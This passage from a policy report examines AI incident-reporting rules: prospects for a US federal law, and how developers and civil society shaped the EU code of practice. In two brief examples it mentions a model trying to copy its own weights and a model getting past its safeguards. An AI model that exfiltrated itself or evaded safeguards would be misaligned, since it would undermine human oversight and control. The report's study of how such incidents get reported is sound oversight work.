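Other events could have contributed. Since June, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their hacking incidents, and in September OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. The election result may also have reflected voters' views on AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result is weak evidence of voters' views on reporting rules, and some of those voters may mainly have been worried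 about their electricity bills.

#### Prospects for a federal law

The House bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House but only 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed. They would also fall short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. A federal reporting law will therefore probably need Republican support, and a deal to win that support could bring back limits on state laws.

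Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after a company reports a serious incident, according to De Mooy. Support for reporting extends beyond safety groups to the Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, which has called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the most dangerous models.

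At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive Matt Schruers said that companies wanted a "harmonized national approach" and that overriding state laws was not a goal in itself. He argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. EPIC's director Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia objected to the original three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

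Schruers' cost argument applies better to AI rules in general than to frontier reporting, since few small businesses train models above the computing threshold. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI, so it can't be used to estimate what incident reports would cost.

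Trahan's new approach could still produce disputes over which law is stricter. For example, Congress might give developers 15 days to report but include break-ins that injure nobody. New York's law would then have the shorter deadline, but the federal law would cover more incidents. A court could let New York keep its 72-hour deadline for the few events on its list, or decide that the federal law protects people better overall and replaces New York's. Companies and advocacy groups will have reasons to comment on the clause about which law applies when Trahan publishes it.

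## How the EU drafted its reporting rules with companies and civil society

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Independent experts then released three drafts of a voluntary code of practice describing how developers can comply, and took comments on each. In the US, by contrast, legislators, governors and companies settled much of the wording of the state reporting laws in private. The EU code also covers copyright and training data, so some of the evidence about who shaped it concerns AI policy in general.

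### The participants and the drafters

The European Commission began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024, which received almost 430 submissions, according to its *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). The Commission named the kinds of respondents but did not say how many of each there were, so outsiders can't calculate industry's share the way Tallberg and colleagues did for the 2020 White Paper consultation. SIIA, a trade association that also commented on the BIS proposal, responded with *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024).

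The Commission separately invited applications to help draft the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, which was open only to eligible applicants who had signed up by 25 August (the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024)). They included developers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that the Commission approved nearly 400 organisations. The attendance figure probably includes individual experts and multiple people from some organisations.

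The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance respectively. The governance group handled the provisions on incident reports and outside evaluation.

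Several of these experts already held views on reporting. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, works at a non-profit research centre. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on which he was lead author, doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Ideas that advocacy groups favoured could therefore reach the text through its drafters, even if nobody submitted them as comments.

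| Version | Released | Time for written comments | Days until the next version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 35 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year | 82 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 121 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had 60 days in total to comment on the three drafts. Comments on the last draft closed on 30 March, and the drafters took another 102 days to produce the final text, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May by more than two months.

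### Who could speak to the drafters

Developers could attend the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission justified the workshops by pointing out that the code was mainly addressed to developers. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to give everyone in the wider process high-level minutes.

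The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed a fourth round of developer workshops for late March 2025. In a joint investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl reported that, according to sources, the minutes never reached other participants. They also counted 15 US companies on the reported invitation list, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those 15 made up nearly half of the list, so just over 30 companies had this extra access, or about one in twelve of the approved organisations.

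The remaining organisations relied on written comments and large online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through a web tool and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They had no chat function and couldn't unmute themselves. A staff member at Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could react to speakers only with emojis. The Commission, by contrast, said they could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. The two accounts are partly compatible because participants could apply for speaking slots, but the investigation found that the deadline sometimes passed before the relevant draft was available.

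Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. The chairs announced plans for one along with the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Article 19 staff member said officials told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. By then, developers had been meeting the chairs for about five months.

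Small staffs made these limits worse. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the entire process, and a participant from a non-profit said the large technology companies had more policy staff than all the groups combined. The European Writers' Council had trouble finding allies. Its secretary general asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, then wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

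*No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the EU's recent packages of laws to simplify regulation. Ordinary citizens had little access to the targeted online meetings, and most attendees came from interest organisations. This finding concerns EU lawmaking in general and is not direct evidence of who influenced the code.

### The dispute over privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their findings in April 2025. They mainly accused large technology companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the code. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council also called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

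Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own pages, which describe channels reserved for developers. A better defence is that the developers who would have to carry out the code know what a test costs and how long it takes, and drafters needed that information.

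In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because developers were a small minority in the plenary but had much more direct contact with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, in which the Commission gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

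The campaign groups also objected to the contractors the Commission hired to help run the process. Microsoft had contracted Wavestone, a French consultancy, to help French companies adopt its AI assistant. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services, and large technology companies were paying members of the think tank CEPS. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

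The investigation gives no example of a slanted summary, though one could matter a great deal when 354 submissions arrive within two weeks. A professor of public management told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, citing its clients' privacy, and the other two contractors did not respond. In June 2025, the campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

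The criticism continued during the long gap before the final text. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process. Officials again denied that industry pressure had weakened the code, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The evidence that access was unequal is strong because the Commission's own descriptions confirm most of it. Evidence of what that access achieved is weaker, because it comes largely from anonymous interviews and lobbying papers and has to be checked against the text one provision at a time.

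### How the reporting provisions changed

The chairs deliberately kept the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) general and included many open questions. The table compares its main reporting provisions with those in the final code.

| Provision | First draft | Final code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay", with no number of days | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
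| Near misses | Developers report them to the AI Office | Mainly supporting information in reports on serious incidents |
| Safety report on a new model | Sent to the AI Office before release | Due by release, with up to 15 more business days in some cases |
| Publication | Safety reports, with redactions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Required, with two main exceptions |

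The deadlines became stricter, while the duties on near misses and publication became weaker. The rules on outside evaluation became more definite but gained explicit exceptions. It would therefore be too broad to say that companies simply weakened the reporting rules.

#### Incident deadlines

The final code's reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The chairs probably borrowed most of these deadlines from Article 73 of the AI Act, which already set deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In the first draft, they had asked whether to borrow the Act's definition of an incident from the rules for AI systems. A submission may also have asked for the code's deadlines.

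The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 73. It is the most important difference from the US state laws, because a breach can be reportable even if it injures no one. Advocacy groups would have had good reason to ask for the deadline, but so would a cybersecurity agency or a member of the governance group. Establishing why the drafters included it would require the submissions and the drafters' notes.

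By contrast, the code's reporting rules for near misses became looser between the first draft and the final version. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a model's failed attempt to copy its own weights. The AI Office would have received a report of that attempt under the first draft, but under the final code it might learn of it only if a related incident later caused harm. Fewer reports would suit developers, but the AI Office also had a reason to avoid sorting through hundreds of minor events. The public record doesn't show who asked for the change.

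#### Safety reports and publication

The first draft would have required developers to send the AI Office the same safety report they used internally, before the decision it concerned, especially a decision to put a model on the market. If a company planned to release a model on 1 June, officials might have had a few days to raise concerns. Under the final code, the company can submit the report on 1 June. In some cases it can submit a provisional report that day and the full one up to three weeks later, so officials may only be able to react after release.

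The drafters had expected objections to publication. In the first draft they asked how burdensome it would be, given that companies already published similar documents, and whether some disclosures could increase risk. In their lobbying papers, Google and Microsoft argued more generally that the code went "beyond the scope of the AI Act". That argument has some merit when applied to publication, since the Act doesn't require developers to publish their safety reports, and the Commission's lawyers could have reached the same conclusion without the companies' papers.

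#### Outside evaluation

An unnamed representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had pushed back against external evaluation, though much less than against the copyright rules. This is evidence that companies wanted the evaluation duty weakened, but it doesn't include the wording they proposed.

The final code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The drafters were worried about a shortage of evaluators before anyone commented on the text. Their first draft asked how to allow for the "current immaturity" of the evaluation industry, so the second exception may not have been a concession to AI companies.

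An exception for a shortage also depends on how hard the company looks. The code requires an early search, so a developer that contacts one small laboratory a week before release should not qualify. This condition protects the duty better than the first draft's "sufficient" testing would have, because the AI Office can check when the search began.

#### The best-documented change

The change that most clearly matches a request concerns discrimination. It affects reporting indirectly, because developers' safety reports cover the systemic risks they are to assess under the code.

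The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every covered developer had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move it to a list of optional risks, and the chairs did so in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a success for the two companies, which is more plausible because they requested this specific change than if they had only complained about burdens in general.

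This evidence is still weaker than the evidence from California, where the senator who introduced SB 1047 credited Anthropic's suggestions, because the chairs did not credit Google or Microsoft. They may have heard the same argument from other companies or national governments, or decided that discrimination didn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to the most capable models. Simple hiring software, for instance, can also be biased.

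Civil society groups protested in an open letter against making protections for fundamental rights voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The final code still leaves discrimination out of its four named risks, but developers who follow it have to consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. The letters may have contributed to this partial reversal, but the main evidence is the timing.

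### The separate consultation on serious incidents

On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and asked for comments by 7 November. The draft covered only Article 73, under which companies report incidents with high-risk AI systems to national authorities. The law firm Freshfields points out that it did not cover the separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

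In its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*, the European Commission asked for examples of incidents that companies would have to report and suggestions for points to clarify. It also asked how the reporting duty would interact with other reporting laws. A hospital, for example, might have to report one failure of an AI diagnostic tool under both the AI Act and medical device rules. The six-week comment period was more than twice as long as the one for the code's third draft.

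The Commission doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of who answered the consultation, or a final version of the guidance. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft. The delay matters less now that EU legislators have postponed the reporting duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

The Commission has published a separate incident-reporting template for frontier models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A template can matter as much as a deadline, because if the form has a field for the harm caused but none for how the model got past its safeguards, officials may receive a report on time that omits the most useful fact.

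### Tracing requests with software

Researchers could more easily match requests with changes if they could search every submission at once. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of work and tests it on 4,322 responses to the Commission's consultation on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The results don't show who influences AI reporting rules, but the method could help researchers study that question.

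1. The software converts PDF attachments into text and splits them into paragraphs. It treats each short response typed into the web form as a single passage.
2. A language model reads each passage and assigns it to one or more of seven topics that the Commission planned to address, or proposes a new topic if none fits.
3. For every topic, the model must copy out the exact words that support its choice.
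4. The researchers compare those quotations with the original text.

The tool found 15,368 mentions of topics and supported them with 20,951 quotations, 99.1 per cent of which matched the source. About 11 per cent of the mentions fell outside the seven planned topics. Some of these were about age verification, digital ownership and censorship by payment processors. A researcher using only the Commission's categories would have missed these concerns.

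The high match rate shows that the model rarely invented quotations, but it may still have chosen the wrong topic. A bigger problem for studying influence is that the tool records the topic of a response but not what the writer wants. If one group asked for a two-day incident deadline and a company called two days impossible, the tool would put both under the same topic. A researcher studying the code would need to add each commenter's position and proposed wording, then compare them with the next draft.

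The researcher would also need the submissions. The Digital Fairness Act responses were available on a public portal, but participants in the code sent their comments on the drafts through a dedicated platform. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, the legal scholar Veale asked the Commission for the answers to the original 2024 consultation. Another request on AsktheEU, a website for obtaining EU documents, was for lists of who took part in each drafting round. For a US proposed rule, the responses and the names of those who sent them would normally be in the docket, except for material that commenters had marked as confidential.

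### How the process compares with US notice and comment

Because the code went through three drafts, a researcher can date changes more precisely, and rule out more explanations, than with a US agency rule, which usually has one published proposal and one final version. For example, the letter criticising the code that the US government sent the Commission in April 2025 can't have caused the chairs to move discrimination to the optional list, because they had already done so in March. The lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft remain a possible cause.

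The advantage disappears after the third draft, because the drafters then spent more than three months writing the final text without showing the public another version. Any changes in that period could have come from written comments, private meetings or pressure from governments. The chairs did not have to follow any equivalent of the US rule that a final text must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

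The code's drafters also had no duty to answer comments. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) said that participants' feedback had led to "substantial changes", but did not explain which comments had led to which changes. A US agency would have had to answer a serious objection to its deadline for reporting incidents or risk losing in court. Even when an agency does not change the text, researchers can compare the reasons in its answer with the comments.

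European groups can instead complain to the Ombudsman, which lets them contest a documentation provision after the drafting has ended. In February 2026, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into whether the code wrongly exempts developers from keeping some information on energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). A member of the European Parliament had complained.

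Developers also had leverage because the code was voluntary. They could refuse to sign it, whereas a company can't opt out of a binding US rule. Meta threatened not to sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative said the exercise would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters had to offer enough to get them. Advocacy groups' only threat was to walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did, and some stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them.

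Google eventually signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the full code, and Meta isn't among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident-reporting provisions. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Developers therefore still have a regular forum with the regulator, and discussions there about what counts as a "serious" breach could affect how many incidents they report.
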